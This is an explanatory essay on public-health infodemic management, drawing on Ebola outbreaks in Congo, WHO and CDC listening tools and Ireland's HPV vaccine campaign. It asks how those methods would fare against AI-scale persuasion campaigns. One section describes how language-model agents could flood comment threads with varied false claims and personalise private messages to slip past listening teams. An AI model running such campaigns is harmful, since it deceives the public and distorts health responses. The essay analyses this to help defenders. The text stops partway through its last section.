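# What public health infodemic management teaches about responding to AI-scale persuasion campaigns

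## What are infodemic management and AI-scale persuasion?

An infodemic is too much information during a disease outbreak, some of it false or misleading, so that people struggle to know what to do. Infodemic management is the systematic work of listening to, analysing and answering public questions and rumours in a health emergency. Health agencies named this work and gave it most of its current form during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people still wrote nearly everything that other people read. An AI-scale persuasion campaign is an organised effort to change beliefs or behaviour in which AI writes, varies, targets or delivers most of the messages. Its subject may be a vaccine, an election or a war. Much like the public in an outbreak, the people it targets meet more claims than they can check and trust few of the sources. This similarity is why it makes sense to ask whether public health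 methods would work against such campaigns.

### Where the terms came from

David Rothkopf coined "infodemic", short for "information epidemic", in *When the Buzz Bites Back* (2003), a Washington Post article about the SARS outbreak. He meant a few facts mixed with fear and rumour, which modern media spread so fast that the effects were far out of proportion to the danger. In the Chinese province of Guangdong, officials refused to acknowledge the outbreak, rumours travelled by text message, and people bought white vinegar as a disinfectant, paying as much as $18 for a bottle that normally cost 50 cents. Rothkopf advised officials to watch the web and local media for early signs and to present the facts fully and quickly, but said this did not mean repressing information.

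The term "infodemiology" is a year older. Gunther Eysenbach, who founded the Journal of Medical Internet Research, introduced it in 2002 by analogy with epidemiology, the study of how diseases are distributed and why. According to *Advancing Infodemiology in a Digital Intensive Era* (Mackey, 2022), Eysenbach deliberately left the word "misinformation" out of the original definition because researchers could not agree on what counted as misinformation. The new science was meant to look for gaps between the best evidence and what most people do or believe.

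The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, adopted the word "infodemic" at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In its *Novel Coronavirus(2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020) of 2 February, when there were 14,557 confirmed cases worldwide, WHO described an over-abundance of information, accurate and inaccurate, that made trustworthy guidance hard to find. Its staff were already working around the clock to identify and refute the most harmful rumours. Two weeks later the agency's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, popularized the word in a speech that WHO published as *Munich Security Conference* (2020), in which he said, "we're not just fighting an epidemic; we're fighting an infodemic." A public consultation followed in April and a first conference on infodemiology in June. Delsol and Trithart (2023), in *The UN’s Response to the COVID-19 Infodemic*,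 note that WHO and the children's agency UNICEF had already dealt with false claims in vaccination campaigns and recent Ebola outbreaks, but that the scale of the COVID-19 infodemic overwhelmed their capacity.

WHO, in *Infodemic*, its standing overview of the subject, sorts the work into four kinds of activity:

- listening to a community's concerns and questions
- promoting understanding of the risk and of what health experts advise
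- building resilience to misinformation
- engaging and empowering communities to take positive action

Social listening is the regular collection and analysis of what people say about a subject, online and offline. Community feedback consists of the questions, rumours and complaints that staff gather face to face, by phone or through radio and pass to the response team. In a rapid response, the team answers what it learns from either source within hours or days, or changes a service because of it.

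### One outbreak and one rumour

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared its 17th Ebola outbreak. The rare Bundibugyo type of the virus caused it, and there was no approved vaccine or treatment for that type. By August this was the deadliest outbreak in the country's history (UN News, in allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa*, 2026). By 17 November the count had passed 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths (WHO, 2026).

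From the first days of the Ebola outbreak, there was a rumour that somebody had invented or was exaggerating it for money. Monitors call this rumour "Ebola business". WHO's *AIRA Infodemic Trends Report 1–15 May 2026* (2026) listed it as one concern among several. The report is a bulletin of the Africa Infodemic Response Alliance (AIRA), a listening network that WHO hosts. By WHO's *AIRA Infodemic Trends Report 16–31 May 2026* (2026), the rumour had become highly visible in Kenya and Nigeria as well as Congo.

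The rumour shows the difference between a message and a narrative. A message is a single post, comment, video or chat reply. A narrative is the storyline that many different messages express, in this case that the outbreak is a way to make money. *Ebola Business* (2026), a briefing by Insecurity Insight, a Swiss-based humanitarian organisation that tracks how social media users talk about aid, quotes two such messages. One commenter wrote, in French, "Ebola = distracting the public + siphoning off money from foreign donors." Another wrote only "Embezzlement in progress", with three laughing faces. The distinction matters for whoever has to reply, because the first commenter denies that there is an epidemic, while the second may well accept that people are dying and suspect officials of theft. A laboratory result might answer the first commenter but would not address the second's suspicion.

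Misinformation and disinformation differ in the intent of the person who spreads the false message. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), in the glossary of its *World Disasters Report 2026* (2026), defines misinformation as false information that people share without meaning to deceive, and disinformation as false information that they create or spread deliberately to deceive or cause harm. A frightened resident of Bunia, the capital of the affected province, who repeats that Ebola is a business is spreading misinformation. A trader who knows that the virus is real and posts the same claim to sell a home remedy is spreading disinformation. Officials can spread misinformation too. After protesters burned isolation tents at Rwampara on 21 May, the communication minister posted that no patient had fled, then corrected the post to say that six had been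 missing for a time. Insecurity Insight's *There is no Ebola in the Congo* (2026) describes this error as feeding the belief that the authorities lie.

Much of the talk was neither kind of falsehood. Commenters asked what the government was doing to limit the spread, and one guessed that a cure already existed. An information void is a question that many people ask and no trusted source has answered, and rumours can fill it. WHO's definition of an infodemic doesn't fit these voids well. Delsol and Trithart object that its words "too much information" overlook people who have too little. One commenter described such a shortage in the outbreak zone, where radio stations carried news for only a few minutes at a time.

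Prebunking means warning people about a false claim and refuting it before they encounter it. The physician Celine Gounder did this in May 2026 in *The Ebola Disinformation Playbook Activated in Under 12 Hours*, which listed the claims that readers would see in the coming days. One was that the outbreak was staged, supposedly proven by a cameraman without protective clothing. Gounder explained that the cameraman had no direct contact with patients. Correction, which the IFRC glossary calls debunking, means refuting a false claim that people have already encountered. In Bunia, the journalist Vérité Johnson started a daily 45-minute radio programme on which health specialists gave updates and listeners phoned in with questions, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *As Ebola spreads in Congo* (2026). A local journalist like Johnson can be a trusted messenger, a person or group whom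 the audience already believes. Gounder's list can also serve as correction, since some readers had probably already seen a few of the claims.

### Rumours are not germs

The word "infodemic" implies that information can behave like a disease. Rothkopf wrote that infodemics behave like any other disease "in virtually every respect", with carriers, symptoms and cures. Tedros said that fake news spreads faster and more easily than the virus. The comparison gave health officials a familiar way to organise, with surveillance, early warning and outbreak response, but critics have objected to it on several grounds.

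Unlike a virus, a rumour has to persuade people, and they judge it by what they have lived through. Samson Gerson, a 52-year-old father of seven in Bunia, told the Associated Press that the hospital did not separate Ebola patients from people with flu, and that from the way it treated people "we deduce it is about money". Gerson's conclusion was wrong, but he reasoned from something he believed he had seen. Sriram Shamasunder made a broader argument in an essay for The New Humanitarian, republished by allAfrica (2026). After an angry crowd burned a treatment tent in Mongbwalu, the centre of the outbreak, international responders offered more education and more correction of misinformation. Shamasunder argued that they assumed people resisted because they did not understand Ebola, and overlooked how colonial medicine had served for centuries to keep a population fit for the extraction of its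 resources.

The attack at Rwampara supports this reading. It began when hospital staff, following Ebola protocol, refused to hand over the body of a local footballer whose parents insisted that he had died of typhoid. Insecurity Insight found that social media commenters rarely mentioned burial, the grievance behind the attacks, and focused instead on the origin of the virus. A team that only tracked online rumours would have missed that grievance. However, the analysts also thought that the conspiracy theories made resistance to burial rules look more legitimate.

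A different objection is that some people who spread falsehoods plan what they do, unlike a virus. *The Playbook of Health Disinformation and the Ebola Outbreak in the DRC* (Nehring and Sittig, 2026), a report for a German political foundation, warns that officials who describe disinformation as a natural pathogen may lose sight of political intent, financial interests and the people responsible.

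Defenders of infodemic management can reply that the practice never depended on the disease metaphor. Listening comes first on WHO's list of activities, and WHO's 2020 overview, *Infodemic Management*, called for "putting people and communities at the centre". Eysenbach's first definition, which describes a gap between evidence and practice, does not depend on the metaphor either. A call-in programme works the same way whether or not its producers think of rumours as germs.

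The reply answers part of the criticism. If responders learn from listening that families want their dead back, and change how they conduct burials, then the disease language does no harm. But Shamasunder complained about what responders did in Mongbwalu, which was to explain and correct, and WHO judged success partly by whether people acted on its guidance. A team may listen just to find out which message to send. The reply also doesn't address the point about planning, since all four of WHO's activities are directed at the public and none at the organiser of a campaign.

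### What AI adds

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it further to follow instructions, and it can then write a comment, a sermon or a radio script on request, in many languages and almost any style. An AI agent is a program that uses such a model to pursue a goal over many steps. The model chooses an action, such as searching the web or sending a post, other software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. A seller of false cures would be running an AI-scale campaign if agents wrote an advertisement in a thousand versions, posted them from many accounts and argued with the doubters who replied, but not if the seller only asked a chatbot to polish one advertisement.

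The Ebola outbreak of 2026 offers no clear example of an AI-scale persuasion campaign. Insecurity Insight examined 819 public posts from its first days, with 1,246 comments on the most popular of them, and found no single actor or network driving the harmful talk. Nehring and Sittig did find that American anti-vaccine activists, supplement sellers and what they call "AI-powered conspiracy channels" posted deliberate falsehoods within hours of WHO's emergency declaration, but none of those posts drew much attention. The outbreak does provide a baseline for comparison, a rumour that people appear to have spread mostly by themselves. An AI-scale campaign would differ from it in three ways.

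An AI-scale persuasion campaign would have an organiser who watches and adapts. A rumour may change as people retell it, but an organiser can deliberately rewrite a message in response to a health ministry's press conference, wait, change the subject or attack the trusted messenger. Organised campaigns are much older than AI. In the 1980s, the Soviet intelligence service ran a worldwide campaign to persuade people that HIV was an American weapon. Nehring and Sittig report that in 2026 Russian propaganda channels gave most of their effort to a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship and only tested a story about a Russian vaccine against Ebola. Defenders facing an organiser need tools that few health teams have had to use, such as coordination detectors, software that looks for accounts behaving more alike than independent accounts would. This software can produce false positives, meaning that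 it wrongly flags genuine accounts or messages as part of a campaign. For example, it might flag two residents of Kinshasa who each paste the same joke about embezzlement without coordinating.

An AI-scale campaign would also produce many more messages. Insecurity Insight judged about 35 percent of the 1,246 comments, or some 436, to be harmful or misleading. A language model could write another 436, all in different words, within minutes. If an organiser had posted them under the same articles, that share would have risen to about 52 percent even if no Congolese reader had changed their mind. A listening team that uses the volume of messages to measure public belief would wrongly conclude that opinion had shifted, and a team that tries to answer messages one by one would fall behind. The number of narratives need not grow nearly as fast, which is the main reason to think responders could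 cope.

Finally, a campaign could personalize its messages, changing each one to suit what is known about the person who receives it. People adapted the Ebola rumour to local concerns without such help. After the United States halted visa applications from Congo, commenters began to allege that Americans had made up the virus to keep the Congolese away from the football World Cup. That version suited football fans in general, and anyone could read it. A chatbot could privately tell a miner one story and a grieving mother another, and answer their objections. Experiments are needed to show how far such messages persuade people, but private messages are already hard for those monitoring rumours to find. In May, aid workers heard of threats to burn health centres in the city of Butembo. Insecurity Insight searched public posts on Facebook and X, found no trace of the threats, and suspected that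 they were circulating in closed groups. The same search would miss a conversation between a resident and a chatbot, and a response team would learn of it only if the resident told someone.

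## How does an infodemic team turn public talk into a response?

Infodemic teams follow a routine that begins with a concern among health staff and ends with a short report advising them what to change. *How to build an infodemic insights report in six steps* (WHO and UNICEF, 2023) describes the routine for newcomers with little money or staff. It draws on the experience of agencies that listened to public talk during the COVID-19 pandemic, including members of AIRA, the network that produced the twice-monthly bulletins on Ebola rumours.

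### The six steps

The team first chooses a question by asking colleagues in the health programme which behaviour worries them, then narrowing the answer to something the data can address, such as why one community still avoids a vaccine that is easy to get. WHO and UNICEF advise against searching for everything people say about a disease, and they leave questions about the health agency's own reputation to its press office.

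Next the team picks its data sources, ideally more than five that arrive regularly, with at least three about the population in question. These can include hotline call logs, search trends, rumour logs, radio monitoring, opinion polls and calls to poison control centres. In an emergency, the data should be no more than two weeks old. A source need not represent the whole population, but the analysts have to know whom it leaves out. In *Establishing Infodemic Management in Germany*, Boender, Schneider and colleagues describe selecting sources for the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health institute. They kept 16 of 42 candidates, most of which the institute could analyse every week.

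In the third step, analysts read each source separately and note the questions, concerns, information voids, narratives and false claims in it, then meet to compare notes. WHO and UNICEF illustrate this in their manual with mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash. On a Reddit forum for LGBTQ+ people, users traded home remedies, such as laying chamomile tea bags on the rash, and complained that they could not find a doctor to diagnose them. The example rates the risk as moderate on this evidence alone, and as high once press coverage, YouTube videos, hotline calls and six community listening sessions add similar evidence.

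The risk level depends on how relevant a narrative is to the population, how widely it circulates, how strongly people react and whether it seems to change what they do. WHO and UNICEF warn against ranking narratives by volume. A rumour that refugees are not eligible for a vaccine can do great harm without leaving one refugee community. High volume can also overstate risk. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, social media users talked a great deal about the disease in Europe and North America, where the risk was extremely low, and less in the affected countries, where fewer people were online. The organiser of an AI-scale campaign could not easily fake a fall in clinic attendance, so a team that looks for effects on behaviour is harder to mislead than one that counts posts.

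The fourth step is to recommend actions. WHO and UNICEF list ten kinds, and fewer than half concern communication. For instance, if families complain that elderly relatives cannot reach a vaccination site, the team should ask for mobile clinics as well as write a web page. The manual tells teams not to recommend more messages out of habit, because messages do not help a community that is angry about empty shelves or rude staff. It also advises against asking for posts to be removed where the health authority cannot enforce this.

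The last two steps are to write the report and to follow it up. The report opens with a three-sentence summary and gives each theme a risk level and an action specific enough for the reader to act on right away. A public report may have to pass scientific, communications and leadership reviews, which can delay it greatly while the talk it describes changes. After sending it out, the team records who received it, what they did and what resulted.

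### Sorting talk by topic

Analysts cannot read millions of posts, so they sort them with a taxonomy, a fixed list of topics. According to The Communication Initiative's *Infodemic Signal Detection During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a summary of WHO's research, the agency's list for English and French posts had 35 subcategories under five headings: the cause of the disease, the illness, the treatment, the interventions of the authorities, and information itself. To find information voids, analysts checked every week from March 2020 how many posts mentioned each subcategory, how fast that number was rising, and whether people were asking questions about it. For up to ten topics, they then checked Google searches to see whether people were also seeking answers there. The same concerns kept coming back, so health authorities had to be ready to answer them repeatedly, in new words.

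A fixed list lets analysts compare weeks, but it can also hide whatever its designers did not expect. WHO and UNICEF therefore tell analysts to build themes from the evidence first and to change the list when something does not fit.

WHO automated the sorting with a platform called EARS, short for Early AI-Supported Response with Social Listening. *Using Machine Learning Technology (Early Artificial Intelligence–Supported Response With Social Listening Platform)* (White, Gombert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. Experts wrote a list of 41 categories under the same five headings and gave each category a set of keywords. The software then linked posts that used similar words. It used the keywords to label the posts most likely to belong to each category, then passed those labels to linked posts as probabilities, repeating this step until the probabilities settled. A post about losing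 one's sense of smell could land under symptoms even if it contained none of the keywords, because it resembled posts that did. The software discarded posts that matched no category.

White and colleagues compared EARS with an ordinary search using the same keywords. They measured precision, the share of retrieved posts that belonged to the category, and recall, the share of relevant posts that the method found. EARS scored higher on both measures in English and Spanish, the two languages they tested. Between December 2020 and February 2022, the platform collected 215 million posts in nine languages from 30 countries.

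Two of EARS's design choices matter for AI-scale campaigns. It left out retweets so that one viral post would not drown out other opinions. This keeps people from inflating the count by copying a message, but a program could still inflate it by writing the same claim in a thousand different ways, since each version would count as a separate opinion. Its nine languages did not include Swahili or Lingala, which many people in Congo use to discuss Ebola.

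### Coding what people say at the door

During the Ebola outbreak of 2018–2020 in north-eastern Congo, Red Cross volunteers went from house to house in communities with cases and wrote down the questions, statements, suggestions and thanks they heard. They soon had thousands of notes and no quick way to find patterns in them. *Progressive Development of a New Tool for Rapid Thematic Analysis* (Earle-Richardson, Nestor and Prue, 2025) describes how social scientists at the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) built a spreadsheet to do this. Over 18 months the team produced more than 80 reports, each on 1,000 to 3,000 comments, and sent each one to the Red Cross within about two weeks of data collection. By the following year Congolese staff were running the system. The volunteers eventually gathered more than 350,000 comments.

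The spreadsheet grew into the CDC Excel Tool for Thematic Analysis, which is free and requires no prior training. The analyst pastes in the text, one sentence per row, and chooses two labels, or codes, for each sentence from drop-down menus. The broad code gives the general topic and the specific code gives the detail. A complaint that a burial team arrived unannounced might be coded "reactions to the response" (broad) and "burials" (specific). The tool then counts the codes and displays the sentences under each. The analyst groups related codes into themes, picks a quotation to represent each theme and returns to the original question.

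An optional third code flags a sentence for immediate follow-up, so that staff can act on an urgent comment before the full analysis is done. The CDC team added it after earlier emergencies in which residents noticed failures before officials did. During the 2016–2017 Zika outbreak in Puerto Rico, officials learned from community feedback that testing for pregnant women and the distribution of prevention kits were not working properly, and they immediately moved to fix the problems.

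Coding by hand can also find problems that a search for misinformation would miss because they involve no false claim. In Uganda, researchers who used the tool's method interviewed Ebola survivors and health workers after the 2022 outbreak. They found that well-meant home visits and public handouts of supplies singled survivors out and added to the stigma they faced.

Hand coding is slow, however, and Earle-Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that very large datasets are hard to group into themes. The tool also cannot automatically compare how two analysts coded the same text. Its developers are studying how AI might speed up the coding. The method has an advantage when many messages are machine-written, because a volunteer heard each comment from a person, even if that person was repeating something a chatbot wrote.

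### One week of talk about Ebola

Insecurity Insight's briefing *What Evidence That These Statistics Are Not Lies?* (2026) shows most of the routine applied to one week of the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, from the evening of 15 June to 22 June. Analysts collected 1,547 public posts that mentioned Ebola and read 4,382 comments from accounts with Congolese internet addresses. They compared these with 508 clips from six radio stations.

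Comments rose 33 percent from the previous week, but Insecurity Insight concluded that the surge should not be read as rising concern about the Ebola outbreak. Five posts drew 53 percent of the comments. A statement by the opposition politician Martin Fayulu, linking the national football team's World Cup performance to the government's failures, drew 1,160. Most people who replied to the big political posts were celebrating the team or arguing about parties.

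About 2 percent of the comments were harmful or misleading, down from about 5 percent the week before. The growth in football talk explains only part of this fall, because the percentages imply that the number of harmful comments also dropped, from roughly 164 to 88. Both percentages come from a search for keywords linked to explicit narratives, such as denial of the epidemic or the "Ebola business" rumour. The search misses sarcasm and hints, so Insecurity Insight treats the result as an approximate minimum. The true share may be much higher. For comments from the outbreak's first days, the same search gives about 6 percent, whereas analysts had originally judged about 35 percent harmful or misleading. The analysts may have used a wider definition, but the gap is so large that the 2 percent figure is more useful for comparing weeks than for estimating how many people believe a rumour.

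The analysts then traced each harmful narrative through a chain of four links. The trigger is the event that set off the comments, the grievance is the complaint that feeds the narrative, and the intervention is what aid workers could do about either.

The week's main chain of events began when a health organisation warned of "dangerous gaps" in the response. Patrick Muyaya, the government's spokesman, rejected the criticism as alarmist and on 19 June posted a summary of the government's reply on X. Commenters complained that health workers had reportedly gone five to six months without pay while public money seemed to go on World Cup tickets. One asked Muyaya, "how much have you embezzled so far?" These complaints fed the "Ebola business" narrative, with the accusation aimed at the government rather than the organisation that had criticised it.

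For the intervention, Insecurity Insight suggested that responders avoid talking about funding policy, which local people cannot verify, and describe concrete benefits such as better food for patients and better protection and pay for staff. The same briefing also urged radio stations to add messages about funding transparency, which is hard to reconcile with the first suggestion. Neither suggestion would get the health workers paid, so WHO and UNICEF's manual would also call for a recommendation on wages, though an aid organisation may have little say over what a government pays its staff.

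Denial of the epidemic had a simpler explanation. Officials had told the public that this type of Ebola had no treatment, and then announced that patients had recovered. Commenters reasonably asked what medicine the survivors had received. This was an information void, so the analysts advised health staff to explain repeatedly how supportive care helps patients survive, and to let willing survivors tell their own stories. The rumour that the virus was a weapon had almost disappeared, and they recommended prebunking it rather than rebutting it. They proposed almost no response to the political comments, which they regarded as legitimate speech.

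Other evidence from the same week shows that a low share of harmful comments did not mean a low risk of violence. Analysts from the aid organisation Mercy Corps, using information collected in Bunia, recorded rumours that blamed the Hema or Nande communities for spreading Ebola. This ethnic element was less visible online. On 19 June in the city of Beni, residents attacked two health workers who had come to disinfect a dead person's home, reportedly accusing them of fabricating the disease for gain.

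Radio broadcasters mostly corrected myths about the disease, while online commenters were angry about money. Insecurity Insight took this as a mismatch between what the public was asking and what it was being told. But the commenters and the radio listeners may have been largely different people, because 885 of the posts came from the capital, Kinshasa, far from the outbreak in the east. A station near the outbreak that dropped its corrections because of the comments might have been responding to people who weren't its listeners.

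Insecurity Insight published the briefing on 29 June, a week after monitoring ended. By then the oldest comments were two weeks old, the limit WHO and UNICEF set for emergencies, and Muyaya's post was ten days old. That delay matters little for a lasting grievance such as unpaid wages, but it would matter far more against an organiser who rewrites a story every day.

### How often do findings lead to action?

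Nobody has published a figure for how many of these recommendations health officials carry out. The largest collection of them comes from South Africa, where a national working group followed AIRA's guidelines to produce regular reports on public talk about COVID-19. Combrink, Mkungeka and colleagues (2026), in *Managing an infodemic in the global south*, gathered 91 of these reports from 2021 to 2023. They found 964 instances of misinformation and 573 recommended actions. Side effects were the most common subject of the misinformation. They matched each action to misinformation in the same report but did not evaluate whether the actions worked, and they urged health officials to begin recording the actions they take.

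Of the 573 recommendations, 299 concerned communication, development and governance, 148 community engagement and 97 education. Together these make up 95 percent. Only six dealt with logistics and preventive materials. The categories are broad, and the largest includes some governance matters, but the pattern resembles the habit of defaulting to communication that WHO and UNICEF warn against.

Combrink and colleagues also propose a scale for deciding which claims need a response. It rates a claim as low, medium or high harm according to its reach, the engagement it attracts and signs that people are acting on it. This would help a small team set priorities. But the rumour about refugees would probably score low, and someone running many fake accounts could push a harmless claim up the scale.

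*Turning Social Listening Data into Action* (Posada, Lopez Iñigo and Sport, 2022), a study for the media-support organisation Internews, examines why findings go unused. It draws on seven interviews with staff of organisations that had listened to public talk during the pandemic, including AIRA, UNICEF and the Nigeria Centre for Disease Control. Some findings had changed services. For example, one national public health institute learned that people in certain regions preferred the Janssen vaccine and directed it there. More often the findings changed what organisations said, and most interviewees regretted that the findings had so little effect on wider planning of services and supplies.

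The researchers identified thirteen barriers across every stage of the work. The reports mostly reached communication specialists, who could rewrite a leaflet but couldn't relocate a clinic. Managers trusted surveys and disease data more than comments from people who did not represent the population. Donors had often approved project plans a year in advance, which left little room for changes. Some organisations kept criticism of their own work private, and partners could spend so long deciding whose logo should appear on a document that its findings went out of date. In one country, listening showed that communities wanted more information about vaccines, but for political reasons organisations hesitated to provide it before the government did.

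Posada and colleagues present their findings as anecdotal, and their interviewees were judging their own work. But the interviewees had reason to report successes, which makes their account of missed opportunities more credible. One explained that recommendations were rarely carried out unless somebody had the job of following them up. The researchers proposed a shared list that would assign each action to a person and record the result, much like the table in the manual WHO and UNICEF published the following year. Another interviewee feared that donors would stop paying for listening if nobody could prove that it changed anything.

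## Did infodemic management change the course of outbreaks?

Donors who ask for proof want to know whether an outbreak went better than it would have without the listening, with fewer infections, fewer attacks on health workers or more people vaccinated. Most of the many published studies of infodemic management measure narrower outcomes. The better clues come from a few whole programmes, but it is hard to separate the effect of listening from everything else that happened at the same time.

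### What the published studies measure

The systematic review *Management of infodemics in outbreaks or health crises* (2024) searched medical databases for studies of how health organisations had responded to infodemics and whether the responses worked. It accepted studies of any outbreak from any year. The search, run in June 2023, returned 945 records, and 29 studies met the criteria. All 29 concern COVID-19, and none deals with Ebola, although agencies had been answering rumours about that disease for years.

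The reviewers concluded that most of the interventions reduced the harm done by the infodemic, but that the evidence was not robust. They did not combine the results into one estimate because the studies differed so much in method and population. The result they report most fully comes from a course that taught Italian medical students to judge medical information. The students' average score for digital health literacy rose from 2.9 to 4.2. The course may well have made them better doctors, but the score doesn't measure infections or vaccinations. Around a third of the studies mainly described the flow of information, for example by tracking which words people typed into Google.

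The reviewers left out studies that did not measure effects on the public. That was reasonable given their question, but it excludes programmes whose staff never measured results. Staff with disappointing results also have less reason to publish them. Most of the 29 studies looked only at misinformation, not at the unanswered questions and shortages of information that take up much of an infodemic team's time.

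John, Gorman and Scales looked at far more programmes but did not measure whether any of them worked. In *Understanding Interventions to Address Infodemics Through Epidemiological, Socioecological, and Environmental Health Models* (2025), they sorted 379 interventions from the pandemic, including government policies, fact-checking tools, online games and handbooks, using three frameworks from public health research. Most interventions aimed to change individuals, and only 11 percent acted on more than one level of society, such as individuals and public policy together. More than three times as many tried to increase reliable information as tried to reduce unreliable information.

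Many of the interventions were resources with no way of reaching the people who were supposed to use them. John and colleagues call this the "Field of Dreams Fallacy", after the film about a farmer who builds a baseball field believing that players will come. Some of the 379 interventions therefore had little chance of changing an outbreak. Interventions meant to help people resist falsehoods also tended to be a single course or game, with nothing later to reinforce the lesson.

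### Ebola in Congo, 2018–2020

Congo's tenth Ebola outbreak infected 3,481 people and killed 2,299 of them between August 2018 and June 2020, according to *The Democratic Republic of Congo's 10th Ebola response* (Crawford, Holloway and colleagues, 2021). It spread through the east of the country, a region with more than a hundred armed groups and a long history of opposition to the national government. In December 2018 the government excluded several areas there from the national elections, citing Ebola, and many residents concluded that politicians had invented the disease to stop them from voting.

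Aid workers have since said that opposition during the outbreak eased only after agencies invested in listening. Mercy Corps' *Responding to the Kivu Ebola Epidemic (2018-2020)* places the turning point at the "system-wide scale up" of mid-2019, when the United Nations and its partners reorganised the response and promised a more community-centred approach. Cases fell sharply afterwards. Marcela Ascuntar of Mercy Corps, in the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Community first*, reports about 112 new cases a week at the peak in May 2019 and an average of eight a week in the first three weeks of November.

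The dates support the claim less well than they seem to. Red Cross volunteers, eventually more than 800, began taking notes door to door in August 2018, the month the government declared the outbreak and about nine months before cases peaked. Crawford and colleagues found that during those months infections rose, armed groups attacked responders more directly and communities became more resistant. Field staff had recognised early that the strategy did not suit the region, but their leaders took months to reconsider it.

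*Collective approaches to risk communication and community engagement in the Ebola response* (Dewulf, Mushagalusa Ciza et al., 2020) attributes part of the delay to the medical staff who dominated the response and gave work with communities a low priority. The change in mid-2019 was therefore that leaders became more willing to act on what agencies were already hearing, though this change was partial. Some months after the scale-up, Ascuntar wrote that more organisations were collecting feedback but few were perceptibly adapting their activities.

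The main data on opposition over time come from the volunteers' notes. Earle-Richardson, Erlach and colleagues (*New Mixed Methods Approach for Monitoring Community Perceptions of Ebola*, 2021) analysed 292,232 comments recorded between August 2018 and February 2020, 78 percent of them from the health zones of Beni, Mabalako, Katwa and Butembo. They plotted how often each subject came up each month and looked for events in the response that might explain any marked changes.

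Comments about burials changed most clearly. Early on, many people believed burial teams were mutilating bodies or stealing organs. Responders replaced opaque body bags with ones that had a clear window, so relatives could see the dead person's face. Where custom allowed only men to carry the dead, responders recruited all-male teams. Talk of mutilation and theft declined in all four zones, and in Beni it did not increase when cases rose again.

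Complaints about vaccination followed a similar but weaker pattern. Responders had offered the vaccine only to patients' contacts and the contacts of those contacts, a method called ring vaccination. Residents who did not know the reasoning saw favouritism, and over 14,000 comments asked for more people to be vaccinated. In June 2019 responders widened eligibility, and vaccinations in Beni rose sharply that summer. Requests to expand vaccination became somewhat less frequent in three of the four zones. In Mabalako, both requests and cases jumped in May 2019.

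Distrust of treatment centres showed no clear pattern. In Katwa and Butembo it rose along with cases in April and May 2019, around the time of violent attacks on responders. Earle-Richardson and colleagues describe the exercise as exploratory. Most of them worked for the agencies that had built and run the feedback system, so they had some stake in its success. However, they report the subjects that did not improve as well as those that did.

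Their data therefore support a smaller claim than Mercy Corps made. When feedback identified a practice that offended people, and responders changed it, complaints about that practice declined. The data do not show a fall in opposition as a whole, for several reasons:

- Volunteers wrote down what people happened to say and did not sample homes, so the notes cannot show what share of residents held any view.
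- The figures are shares of all comments, so one subject can shrink because people began to talk more about another.
- Team leaders had instructions to stop work for the day when tension became apparent, so the most hostile streets probably left the fewest notes.

Research summarised by The Communication Initiative found that response leaders were more receptive to feedback presented as counts of each theme than as quotations. But Earle-Richardson and colleagues warn that the comments are best treated as qualitative, so some decision-makers seem to have wanted more precision than the comments could give.

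Evidence from outside the feedback system is thinner and less encouraging. In a survey in Beni about a year into the outbreak, which Dewulf and colleagues cite, only 27 percent of people agreed with the decisions of humanitarian workers, and 19 percent thought those workers took their opinion into account. Without another survey that asked the same questions, nobody can tell whether those numbers were rising. WHO counted about 390 attacks on health facilities in Congo in 2019, the year of the scale-up. Ascuntar attributes a third of them to resistance to the response. Even if listening had ended all such resistance, about 260 attacks would have remained.

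Violence also continued after cases fell. In late November 2019, attacks on response teams interrupted their work, and the virus returned to towns that had been free of it. Health Policy Watch's *Violence Against Ebola Responders Plagues Outbreak Response As Case Counts Plateau* reports that WHO advised caution in reading the low weekly counts at the time, because responders could not always reach remote areas. WHO's *Winning community trust in Ebola control* (2020) describes a January 2020 meeting near Butembo where a man asked why the outbreak was taking so long to end. The leader of WHO's anthropology team answered that some people in the community refused to believe in Ebola or to seek treatment.

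Several other things could explain why the outbreak ended. Health workers had a highly protective vaccine and new medicines that reduced deaths, and more than half a billion dollars of aid arrived (*Lessons from the DRC's 10th Ebola epidemic*, The Conversation, 2022). From April 2019 the World Bank paid for temporary jobs in the affected zones, and it credits them with some of the improvement in trust. The election was also over, which removed one motive for claiming that politicians had invented Ebola. Crawford and colleagues attribute the eventual success to late corrections in leadership and strategy, and judge that attempts to repair early mistakes only partly worked. Listening may have contributed to several of these changes. It helped persuade officials to widen vaccination, so it may deserve credit for some of the vaccine's effect, but nobody has worked out how much.

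### Ireland's HPV vaccine

Ireland offers a clearer measure of success because health authorities count vaccinations directly. Since 2010, Irish schools have offered girls a vaccine against the human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer. In the 2014–2015 school year, nearly nine in ten girls in the target age group took it. Then a group of parents who blamed the vaccine for their daughters' long-term illnesses campaigned against it, and newspapers and television carried their stories. European regulators found no evidence that the vaccine caused these illnesses, but by 2016–2017 only about half of girls were taking it.

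The Irish health service responded with new information for parents, training for health workers, quick replies on social media and an alliance of medical, children's and women's organisations. Laura Brennan, a woman in her twenties with terminal cervical cancer, volunteered to speak for the HPV vaccine and became the best-known voice of the campaign. Uptake rose above 60 percent in the following school year and kept rising.

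The timing and size of the recovery make it plausible that the campaign worked, and the recovery was in vaccinations rather than in what people said about them. But the health service did everything at once and nationwide, so nobody can separate Brennan's contribution from that of the training or the leaflets. Politicians and journalists also became more critical of the vaccine's opponents in those years, and a scare may fade as parents see older girls come to no harm. In 2018 a scandal over missed warnings in the national cervical screening programme put cervical cancer on the front pages, which may have encouraged later vaccinations but came too late to explain the first rise in autumn 2017.

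### The 2026 outbreak

The Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak that began in May 2026 is a harder test, since health workers have no licensed vaccine to offer. In the first weeks, according to *In the DRC fighting Ebola means fighting rumours* (Kahondwa, 2026), the infodemic team in Ituri province analysed rumours from social media and neighbourhoods and drafted messages to answer them. Meanwhile, community health workers went from village to village, and radio stations broadcast in local languages.

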